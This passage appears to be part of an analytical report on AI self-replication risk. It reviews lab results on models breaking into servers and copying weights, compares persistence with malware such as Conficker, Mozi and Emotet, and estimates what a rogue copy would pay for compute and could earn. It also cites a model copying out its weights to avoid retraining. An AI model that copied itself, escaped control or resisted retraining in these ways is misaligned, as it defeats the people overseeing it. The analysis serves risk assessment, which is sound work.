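| Model | Working copies | Runs without a refusal | All runs | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 36 | 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 37 | 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 36 | 40 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 47 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
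| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 85 | 127 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 36 | 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 47 | 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 48 | 59 | 33% | 27% |

Whether to count the refusals depends on the threat model. Someone who runs an open-weight model can remove the training that makes it refuse, so the higher figures are more relevant to deliberate misuse. The lower figures better describe how the models responded to the researchers' requests.

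The 81% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 measures its success at installing another model, not at copying itself. Anthropic keeps Opus's weights secret, so the researchers had it install a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model made by Alibaba. Qwen would have had to do any further copying, and it was far less successful, so the 81% is not a copying rate for any population. The 33% for Qwen3.6-27B, which did copy its own weights, is closer to the rate needed for a population model.

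Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. Starting from successful copies of the larger Qwen model, they measured success rates of 9% at the second target and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. The team gave it one instruction at the start and did not intervene. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the team ended the experiment. The demonstration is good evidence that such a chain is possible, but a single run is not enough to estimate how often a chain would fail.

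Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compared this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, and argued that copies would appear faster than people could find and remove them. But they confused the time an attempt takes with the copying rate. A population that doubled every hour would pass a trillion copies in less than two days, but it would run out of suitable machines long before that. They thought the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers with powerful chips and a flaw that the model could exploit, but they did not test that step.

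The stage-by-stage results are more informative about harm, though the study was not designed to measure it. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only six. The test counted the other 31 runs as failures, but on a real server, an intruder with full control could have deleted or stolen whatever was there. So a model with a low replication score can still have a considerable ability to do one-off harm.

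The agents in this study had instructions to replicate, and Air and colleagues distinguish the ability to copy from the tendency to try. For evidence of the tendency, they cite an older experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in the comparison group. The difference is striking, but it arose in a very specific situation. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought the trajectory was what was new in the Palisade study. That seems fair, because the targets were too easy for the absolute rates to mean much but were equally easy for every model.

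### How step success rates multiply

Clark describes another laboratory worm from 2026 in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 467*. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow built the worm and gave it ready-made tools for copying itself. It uses an open-weight model that fits on a single data-centre chip, and it runs on the machines it has compromised.

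Clark gives separate success rates for the three stages. The worm detected about 80% of the flaws, exploited about 53% of those it had detected, and copied itself in about 88% of the cases where it had got in. The chance of getting through all three stages is the product:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

The three rates can be multiplied only if each is conditional on success at the stage before. The result is lower than any of the three, and the weakest stage limits it most. Raising the worm's exploitation rate from 53% to 80% would increase the overall rate to 56%, while perfect copying would increase it only to 42%.

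Errors at individual steps reduce success more on longer tasks. A model that is 90% reliable at each of ten steps completes all ten about 35% of the time, and one that is 80% reliable does so about 11% of the time. A model can therefore score well on separate tasks, as in *RepliBench*, and still almost always fail at the whole job. A modest improvement at every step can also produce a sudden jump in complete copies, which may partly explain the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

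Results from different studies are hard to compare because the tasks include different steps. The Fudan team's largest models copied themselves in 70% of trials, while a newer Qwen model of about the same size did so in 19% of Palisade's runs. Palisade's task was harder because it also required a break-in, which only 30 of the 47 runs completed. A realistic test would add at least one more factor, the chance of finding a suitable machine. If that chance were 1%, an invented number, the worm's 37% would fall to less than 0.4% per machine it looked at.

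Repeated attempts, however, make success more likely. According to the worm's makers, different copies retry the machines that resisted earlier ones. If every attempt had an independent 37% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 75% of the time, and at least one of five about 90%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since a machine with no flaw that the model can exploit will resist all of them. Where defenders are watching, each failed attempt also gives them another chance to notice.

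### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

All of these systems needed fairly powerful hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman reported on experiments at Anthropic that tested whether household devices would be enough. They concluded that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. They expected such a replicator to be slow, doubling in a matter of days, but hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

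In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. At that rate, the boxes would produce about 34,000 tokens a day, which is very slow for an agent that has to read error messages and try again.

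The researchers ran the replication test on eight cloud computers set up to imitate Android devices, not on the boxes. They put a worm on one computer and gave it the task of spreading to the others. The only open-weight model to complete the whole process was GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them, as multiplying the success rates of the steps would suggest.

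Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights had not changed, so the improvement came from the inherited notes. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicted that this kind of variation would speed up evolution, but here it improved only one part of the copying process, and nobody was removing the copies.

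Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, replied on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers had launched the programs with their own software, explicitly told them to spread, and deliberately left the target machines open to anyone without a login. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a journalist at The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

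Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in their post that the result was an upper bound on real-world success, because the imitation devices required no login. They also said that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, since the devices were too small for it. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their claim was about what small models might soon be able to do, and they meant the experiments to show how many of the pieces already worked.

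Kurtzer's objection that the researchers told the programs to spread matters a great deal if the worry is an AI system that decides to replicate unprompted, but little if the worry is a criminal, who would give the same instruction. The objection about the missing login is more serious, because without a login the test skips a step that might rarely succeed. Many cheap devices are badly secured, but the test did not measure how many a model could get into.

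The separate server is a bigger problem for Anthropic's argument than either of these. If the model that directs the spread runs on one server, switching off that server stops the spread, whatever is left on the other machines. The test therefore did not show that such a replicator would be hard to shut down. It would be hard to shut down if the small devices did all the directing themselves, but no model in the study managed this.

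Zhou and Freeman's post forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 in a simplified test by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators which carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". The Dispute Index notes that they called the 2026 forecast a rough estimate. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters story, went further and reported that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026.

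Saxton ran a much smaller test at home, on a cheap computer with 4 GB of memory that already controlled part of the house. A model with 1 billion parameters ran on it without trouble. The model was given a list of three devices it was allowed to operate, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening with a very small model proves little about larger ones, but it illustrates that a model can fit on a cheap device without being able to carry out a long task there.

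### Defenders, time and damage

According to their published descriptions, none of these experiments included a human defender. Apart from the automatic process in the Shanghai test, they also had no mechanism for removing copies, so the removal rate was close to zero by design. Anthropic's estimated doubling time of days has the same limitation, since nobody knows how long a copy on a TV box would last before the owner unplugged the box or an internet provider noticed the traffic.

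The tests were also too short to show much about persistence. Palisade's chain involved four machines for 2 hours and 41 minutes, or less than 11 machine-hours in total. Even if nothing failed in that time, and the risk of failure was constant, the result would only show with 95% confidence that copies last longer than about three and a half hours on average. By the same calculation, researchers would need about three months of total running time without a failure, split among any number of copies, to show that copies last at least a month on average. That would be affordable for a small model. But unless somebody was also trying to remove the copies, the test would only measure how often they break down by themselves.

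Damage would be harder to measure. The target servers held nothing that anyone needed, and the researchers could have restored a wiped one in a few minutes. They could put realistic data and services on the machines and record what the agent destroyed, copied or interrupted, including in runs where it failed to replicate. In 2025, the AI Security Institute listed complete replication tests in realistic security environments as future work, and warned that the complexity of real systems would make them difficult to build. Even a very good test would run on a closed network and end on a known date. No responsible laboratory can release a replicating system to find out how long it survives, so the best evidence on survival comes from ordinary malware, which criminals and governments have been releasing for decades.

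## How long malware lasts and how much damage it does

Security researchers have tracked malware (malicious software) outside the laboratory for decades, so they know a good deal about how long it survives and how much damage it does. The record has gaps because victims often don't report their losses, and brief, harmless outbreaks leave little trace. The table lists six well-known cases. Their sizes are not strictly comparable, since some are counts of machines and others of internet addresses.

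| Malware | Active | Size | Estimated damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conficker | From November 2008, for more than ten years | Nearly 1 million machines after six years | $72 million from fake antivirus software |
| PlugX worm | From about 2020 to at least 2024 | 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day | Unknown |
| Mozi | From September 2019 to at least 2025 | About 12,500 devices a day in 2025 | Unknown |
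| NotPetya | June 2017, mostly within hours | Unknown | More than $10 billion |
| WannaCry | May 2017, mostly within days | More than 200,000 machines | Up to $4 billion |
| Emotet | 2014 to April 2023, with breaks | 1.6 million machines in under ten months | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

### Worms that outlasted their operators

Conficker spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, but a third of all machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. That month, a group of companies and researchers began to register or block the web addresses where infected machines looked for instructions. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) recounts that this cut the attackers off from most of the botnet, although two slips in March let them regain part of it. In April the attackers used that part to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people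 for $50 to $100 a copy. Police in several countries arrested members of the $72 million ring in 2011.

The Conficker worm kept spreading after the attackers abandoned it. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, and nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the worm first appeared. In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. The decline ranged from about 23% a year in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest.

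Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centres to help internet providers find and warn customers with infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in those countries. Some providers may have ignored the warnings because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so it probably survived mainly on machines whose owners rarely replaced or maintained them.

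How much damage such a population does depends almost entirely on what the machines are doing. If a million infected machines declined by 37% a year, or about 0.13% a day, they would run for about 780 million machine-days before they died out, according to the formula for copy-days. If each machine did one cent of damage a day (an invented figure), the total would be $7.8 million. At $10 a day, it would be $7.8 billion, not far short of the damage NotPetya did.

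The PlugX worm, a more recent case, is a variant of a spying tool that groups linked to the Chinese state have used for more than 15 years. It copies itself onto USB sticks, and all known samples reported to a single internet address. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, describe how their team at the French security company Sekoia took over that address in September 2023, which cost $7 according to The Record. Almost four years after the worm's launch, machines at 90,000 to 100,000 addresses were still contacting that address every day, from more than 170 countries.

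Aimé and Meslay considered the botnet "dead" because its operators had lost control of it, but they warned that anyone who took over the address could send commands to the infected machines. The worm was harmless only because a security company, rather than a criminal, had taken over the address for $7. The French authorities later led an operation to disinfect the machines and, according to Security Affairs, shared it with other countries through Europol.

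Mozi, which infects routers, video recorders and similar devices, comes closer to uncontrolled replication. Infected devices pass the malware and its instructions to one another without a central server. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that disabled it, and many people thought Mozi was finished. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen monitored it for ten months in 2025 (*MoZombie*) and still found about 12,500 infected devices on an average day. Earlier studies had found 10,000 to 20,000 a day in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

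Nobody seemed to be running Mozi. Mohammed and colleagues saw five versions of the malware and five sets of instructions, but no new ones appeared during the study, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022. It could still grow in places. In September 2025 the number of infected sources at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014, perhaps because people there had connected old, insecure devices. The team does not estimate the damage. Infected devices spend much of their time trying to infect others, but the team thought Mozi's creators could take control again.

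### NotPetya and WannaCry

NotPetya started in Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and reached large multinational companies the same day. The shipping company Maersk alone estimated its losses at up to $300 million. NotPetya made its victims' computers unusable, but its own copies needed those computers to run. This is one reason to expect very destructive malware to be short-lived, unless it waits a long time before doing damage.

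WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May 2017, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries within days. In England it disrupted hospitals and doctors' surgeries, and the health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. A widely quoted early estimate of worldwide losses was $4 billion. A security researcher stopped most of the damage on the first day by registering a web address that the worm checked before encrypting anything. If the worm got an answer from the address, it did nothing further.

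WannaCry's damage was over within a week, but copies on unpatched machines kept contacting its kill-switch address for years. Each would have tried to encrypt its machine if the address had gone offline. Counting infected machines would therefore put WannaCry closer to Conficker than a record of its losses would.

Both worms carried the code for their damage, so they needed no instructions after release. Conficker, by contrast, was built only to spread and receive orders, so it became almost harmless when the orders stopped.

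### Emotet

Emotet did damage for much longer. It began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later sold other criminals access to computers they had infected through email attachments, and these customers installed ransomware or stole data. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes several hundred servers around the world that managed the infected machines, spread the malware and served the customers.

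The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, and puts the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars. If the damage were $300 million, that would be less than $200 per computer. The real average is probably lower, since the damage figure seems to cover more years than the count. The losses were also uneven. One school district in North Carolina lost more than $1.4 million and had no working network for about two weeks.

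Emotet's customers did much of this harm in one-off attacks that required access to each victim only once. Emotet made these attacks possible for years by keeping many infected machines available. The Justice Department also attributes hundreds of millions of dollars in damage to Qakbot, a similar botnet that infected more than 700,000 computers. A persistent population can therefore keep doing a lot of harm even if each copy does little, as long as someone keeps finding uses for it.

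In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers and replaced the malware there with their own file. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine update, and it cut them off from Emotet's operators. The file did not remove ransomware or other programs that Emotet's customers had already installed. On 25 April, the police had Emotet uninstall itself from all the computers they could reach.

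Emotet returned ten months after the takedown. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, were installing new copies of Emotet on machines they had already infected. Emotet paused again in July 2022, but by that November the security company Proofpoint was seeing hundreds of thousands of attacks a day, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* (2022). ESET (2023) found that the campaigns stopped abruptly in April 2023.

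For several months in 2021, almost no copies of Emotet were running. Police in Ukraine had arrested two people who managed its servers, but the rest of the group could still write new versions and had business partners willing to help. Anyone who judged Emotet's persistence only by its running copies would have put its end about two years too early.

### How researchers count infected machines

Most figures for the size of a botnet come from sinkholes, which record internet addresses. The number of addresses is a poor measure of the number of infected machines. Many internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time, so a single infected computer can appear in the records under dozens of them. The Conficker sinkhole recorded 223 million addresses in 2009, many times the number of machines that were ever infected at once.

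The size of this error varies by country. When Asghari and colleagues did their study, a German customer's IP address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep the same one for months. A weekly count of addresses would therefore have made Germany look much worse than it was. The team instead used the average number of addresses per hour. This misses machines that are switched off at the time, but it allows a fairer comparison of countries and of how fast they clean up.

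SecurityWeek reports that 2.5 million IP addresses contacted Sekoia's PlugX sinkhole over six months, about 26 times the daily figure. Here too, much of the difference is probably the same machines counted again under new addresses, though some could be machines that people cleaned or that connected only occasionally. The daily figure is the better guide to how many copies are running.

Sinkholes can also undercount. If a provider puts many customers behind one shared address, they look like a single machine. The Conficker study left out India for this reason. The number of infections in China appeared to fall sharply in late 2010, possibly because computers had moved to a newer type of address that the sinkhole could not detect. A fall in the count is weak evidence of a clean-up unless researchers can rule out changes in addressing.

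To measure decline, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each country's counts, with a growth phase followed by a fixed percentage fall each week. The curves explained at least 95% of the variation in each country. But the rate of decline is only the difference between the removal rate and the copying rate. A decline of 0.13% a day could mean that owners clean 0.13% of the machines each day and the worm infects no new ones, or that they clean 10.13% and the worm infects another 10%. If the worm lost its ability to spread and owners kept cleaning at the same rate, the first population would still shrink by 0.13% a day, but the second would shrink by 10.13%.

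Mozi had a large hidden turnover. Mohammed and colleagues tracked the identification number that each device receives when Mozi infects it. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, and the mean was about two days. New infections had to replace roughly half of the population every day to keep it steady. Many of these were probably reinfections, which count as new because the device gets a new number. But 83 devices stayed in the network for the entire measurement period.

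### Infections that end without anyone noticing

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) used a more controlled method to measure how long individual infections last. It studied Mirai, which infects household devices such as cameras and video recorders. The researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers of a European internet provider to three groups. The provider restricted one group's internet access until they dealt with the infection, sent another group only an email, and told the third group nothing for 14 days. The researchers also followed some of the provider's business customers, who never received warnings.

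| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted access | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, no warning | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Nearly three quarters of the infections in the group that received no warning ended within two weeks. The group was small, so the true share could be from about 60% to 85%, but even the low end is far more than the researchers had expected. They counted a customer as clean only if the infection did not show up in any of three data sources for another 21 days.

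Part of the explanation is that Mirai at the time was stored only in a device's working memory, so anyone who switched the device off removed the infection without knowing it. In the group that received no warning, about 37% of infections disappeared within an hour. Business customers may restart their equipment less often, which would explain why their infections lasted longer.

This doesn't explain why so few customers were reinfected. When the team restarted infected devices in a laboratory and put them back online, all but one caught Mirai again within an hour. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined in an earlier phase of the study, only five were reinfected in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues looked for a satisfactory explanation but did not find one.

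For uncontrolled replication, the result means that copies can disappear without a defender, because people switch off devices, replace them or change their settings for reasons unrelated to security. A test without defenders may therefore overestimate how long copies would survive in ordinary homes. Although individual infections ended, the team's broader data showed that the number of Mirai infections stayed roughly constant during the experiment. The researchers expected fewer infections to end by themselves once malware could survive a restart.

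### Dwell time and the lifespan of ransomware groups

Dwell time is how long attackers stay hidden in a company's network. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the intrusions that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false identities. One type of spying malware stayed in networks for nearly 400 days.

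These differences partly reflect what the attackers want. Spies need time to collect information, and they lose their access when someone notices them. Ransomware groups have to reveal themselves to get paid, so a short dwell time may reflect the attacker's schedule more than the defender's skill. The median time between one group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so an intruder who is discovered within a day may still have time to do serious damage.

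Dwell time leaves out undiscovered intrusions, which are likely to include some of the longest. The measured start can also be too late, because many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, and Kutscher notes that investigators then cannot see how a 400-day intrusion began. The measurement ends at discovery, although removing the intruder may take much longer. Air and colleagues compared the speed of AI copying with an earlier dwell-time figure of ten days, but that figure describes human attackers. A large model that takes over a server's chips may go unnoticed for a very different length of time.

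Ransomware brands also seem to be short-lived, though the people behind them and much of their software may last for years. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, calculated that the average ransomware strain was active for 70 days in 2022, down from 265 days in 2020. This measures how long a group collects payments under one name, and criminals often drop a name that has attracted too much attention and carry on under a new one. A shorter average could therefore mean that the police are succeeding or that groups are rebranding more often.

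Botnet takedowns have often had temporary effects for similar reasons. In October 2020 a group of companies took down 94% of TrickBot's core servers. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), at the security company Check Point, still counted more than 140,000 victims in the following 11 months. ITPro's *It's been a bad week for ransomware operators* (2025) reports that police had to act against TrickBot and Qakbot again in May 2025. That operation took down more than 300 servers and led to arrest warrants for 20 people, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). SC Magazine reported that Emotet's alleged leader, known as "Odd", was still at large in 2024.

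### Why old infections often stop mattering

Conficker became almost harmless because its operators lost access to most of the botnet and then gave up. Running a botnet involves finding customers, paying for servers and writing new versions, and operators have little reason to continue when police are investigating them and newer malware makes more money. After the operators leave, most botnets only spread.

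Seizing the command servers has a similar effect, and it can work within a day even when removing the malware would take years. Defenders therefore often settle for cutting off a botnet instead of cleaning every machine, which reduces the harm but leaves the malware in place. This worked well against Conficker, but Emotet's operators rebuilt their botnet within a year.

Malware also becomes less effective with age. Security companies update their software to recognise old programs, the websites those programs depend on disappear, and the flaws they exploit become rarer. Mozi's most common instructions, for example, still direct devices to report to a web address that appears to be offline. But Mozi's survival shows that flaws can be slow to become rarer, since people keep old devices and sometimes connect more of them.

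Old infections can still matter indirectly, because a machine that has had a harmless worm for years is probably open to worse ones. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's sinkhole records with those of GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, and found that about 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. Shared and changing addresses may have inflated this figure, but a day-by-day comparison still found a 6% overlap, far more than chance would produce.

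### Whether the record carries over to AI

An AI system that ran copies of itself might not need an operator. Conficker's copies could only wait for orders, while an agent can choose its next action from a general goal. Without new instructions, it could continue with the old ones, and if it had no command server, defenders could not make it harmless by seizing one. The most reliable way that old malware becomes harmless might therefore not work. This applies mainly to systems that carry their own weights. Kutscher mentions malware that queries hosted language models while it runs, and the model's host can cut off its access.

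An AI system might also adapt to avoid becoming outdated. Conficker's developers wrote several updates in its first months, and Emotet's operators rebuilt their whole business. An agent that could do some of this work itself would combine the software's ability to spread with the operators' ability to recover. No one has observed an AI population doing this outside a laboratory. Adaptation may matter less for survival than one might think, because Mozi's population remained stable for two years even though the malware did not appear to change.

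Mozi and Conficker were small and ran on machines that no one was looking after. A person can own an infected video recorder for years without noticing, because the malware has almost no effect on them. A capable AI model takes up far more memory, keeps the processor busy and may slow down everything else on the machine. The hardware that can run it well is expensive, so owners have good reason to check what their machines are doing. Such hardware is also much scarcer. Conficker stopped growing when it ran out of vulnerable computers, and an AI system that needs data-centre chips would run out of suitable machines sooner.

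Smaller models on cheap devices would get around some of this, which is why Anthropic's researchers tested them. But a model split across many devices needs all of them at once, so it will fail much more often than any one device. The researchers needed 15 TV boxes to run one model slowly. If each box lost its part of the model at random, at a constant rate that matched the 66-hour median for Mirai infections without a warning, half of all such groups would lose at least one box within about four and a half hours. The real time could be longer or shorter, since TV boxes may differ from cameras in how long they stay infected, and a group might be able to replace a lost box.

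Defenders would also probably respond differently to a rogue AI population, which would attract much more attention than Conficker did, at least at first. Conficker declined slowly when hardly anyone had a reason to remove it, so it is a poor guide to what a serious effort could achieve. But the police made a serious effort against Emotet and it still came back, although it had people to rebuild it. If the rogue AI were an open model, anyone who had kept the weights could similarly start a new population after defenders had removed every running copy.

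Some of the longest-lived malware has been simple, which is good reason to think that persistence requires very little intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about how long an AI system would last, since a large model would lose the advantages that helped those programs survive. Copies of a capable AI system would probably be shorter-lived than Conficker's but do more harm per day. This could change if capable models came to run on hardware as cheap and neglected as the devices that Mozi infects.

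## What computing power costs and what an AI system could earn

Unlike Mozi, an AI system on rented hardware stops running when its money runs out. A system that could earn its rent honestly might last for years without hurting anyone. If it could not, it would have to steal money or computing power to keep running.

### The rent for one copy

Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has about 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can hold a one-terabyte model with a little room to spare. Compressing the weights from two bytes each to one cuts the model's size in half, usually with a small loss of quality, and it then fits on eight H100s, older chips with 80 gigabytes each. A small model with 9 billion weights needs 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on a single RTX 4090, a 24-gigabyte graphics card for gaming PCs.

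At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, eight chips cost 8 × 24 × $2.50 = $480 a day. Most actual prices in late 2026 were higher. The November medians in the table come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks the prices that 75 providers advertise. The October figure, from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), is an index of what customers of specialised AI cloud companies paid.

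| Hardware | Price per chip-hour | Chips | Cost per day | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed price | $2.50 | 8 | $480 | $175,000 |
| H100, actual deals, October | $2.74 | 8 | $526 | $192,000 |
| H100, advertised, November | $3.92 | 8 | $753 | $275,000 |
| H200, advertised, November | $4.61 | 8 | $885 | $323,000 |
| RTX 4090, advertised, November | $0.48 | 1 | $11.52 | $4,200 |

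Renting the chips to run a strong open-weight model therefore realistically costs about $885 a day, nearly twice the assumed figure. Prices vary widely. Sarı found H200s offered at $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, which would put the daily cost of eight chips between $401 and $2,646. Nvidia's newer B200 cost more, at $9.52 an hour in late November according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), although it also does more work in that hour. At the bottom of the market, Unit Price Index's *Cloud GPU Rental Live* listed 24-gigabyte cards from $0.16 an hour on 3 December, or less than $4 a day.

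Segerie put the rent of one copy at $24 a day. A strong model on H200s costs about 37 times as much, and a small one on a gaming card costs about half as much. Rent for the 2,000 copy-days in the earlier population example would be $1.77 million for the strong model and $23,000 for the small one.

Copies in a growing population have to earn more than this, because new copies have to pay rent before they earn anything. Suppose each new copy needs a week's rent to get started and the copying rate is 0.10 per day (both invented figures). Each existing copy then has to set aside 0.7 days' rent each day on top of its own. A copy running on eight H200s would have to earn about $1,505 a day.

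Even a system with enough money might not find chips to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by early 2026, capacity without a long contract had sold out for every type of chip, and customers who had some were holding on to it. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour per chip in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At $2.35, eight chips cost about $165,000 for the year. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, such contracts typically require a quarter of the price in advance, or about $41,000.

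The shortage was still visible in November, when Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings, compared with 57% of RTX 4090 listings. These are shares of catalogue entries, and the status of some entries was unknown, so actual availability may have been better. If defenders shut down a server running a large model, a shortage like this would make it harder for the system to replace that copy.

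### What paid work would bring in

The best evidence on what agents could earn comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance jobs such as product design, video animation and data analysis. Its 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges find the agent's work at least as good.

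When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, tested in mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for each of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The average project is worth about $583. If clients paid in full for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, an agent that succeeded 41.3% of the time would earn about $241 per attempt. This estimate would be too high if agents succeeded mainly on low-paying jobs, but it is probably not far off, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects took people longer.

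| Agent | Success rate | Income per attempt | Attempts per day to cover $885 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | $15 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | 15.8% | $92 | 9.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $241 | 3.7 |

A server with eight H200s can work on several projects at once, so it could handle four attempts a day. But Anthropic keeps Fable's weights secret, so a weight-copying system would have to use an open-weight model unless somebody stole the weights of a model like Fable. The best open-weight models are some months behind. With the success rate Fable 5 had in mid-2026, a copy would need almost ten commissions a day to pay its rent.

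A small model on a gaming card would need to earn much less, since one accepted project of average value would pay for about seven weeks of operation. But the published scores are for leading models, which are far larger, and even those could do almost none of this work in 2025. A small model might find simpler work that pays a few dollars a day, but the index doesn't cover such work because it contains only professional commissions.

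A system that copies only its instructions pays for calls to a hosted model instead of renting chips. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for each of the two other models it tested. Fable 5's expected income was $92, so it would have lost money on average if it had used more than about 60% of its budget. At Fable 5.2's success rate, an agent would have an average of $91 left even after spending the full $150. If Fable 5.2 costs no more to run, leading agents may have gone from losing to making money on this kind of work within a few months.

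### Why finished work is not net income

That surplus exists only on paper. In the benchmark, an agent starts with a complete brief, the client's files and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It does not have to find the client, win the job against other bidders or get the client to pay. Its daily net income as a freelancer would be

net income = *n* × (*p* × *v* − *k*) − rent

where *n* is the number of jobs it gets per day, *p* the chance that a client pays, *v* the fee and *k* the other costs of a job, such as commissions and refunds. The automation rate is an estimate of *p*, and the value of the projects is an estimate of *v*. The benchmark contains no information about *n*, and an agent that does excellent work will still go broke if nobody hires it.

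The number of jobs also depends on the success rate. A freelancer whose work is unacceptable six times out of ten will soon have bad reviews. An agent could avoid this by delivering only its good work, but it would have to be able to tell which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a leading model and found that it accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.3% respectively.

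Fees would probably fall too. The $583 average reflects what human professionals charge, but an AI system would also compete with other AI systems. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that prices for AI output plunged in 2026 because of cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If clients could get the same work from an AI company for $150, an independent system would have to match that price. Even with a 41.3% success rate, it would then make $62 per attempt on average and need about 14 attempts a day to cover its rent.

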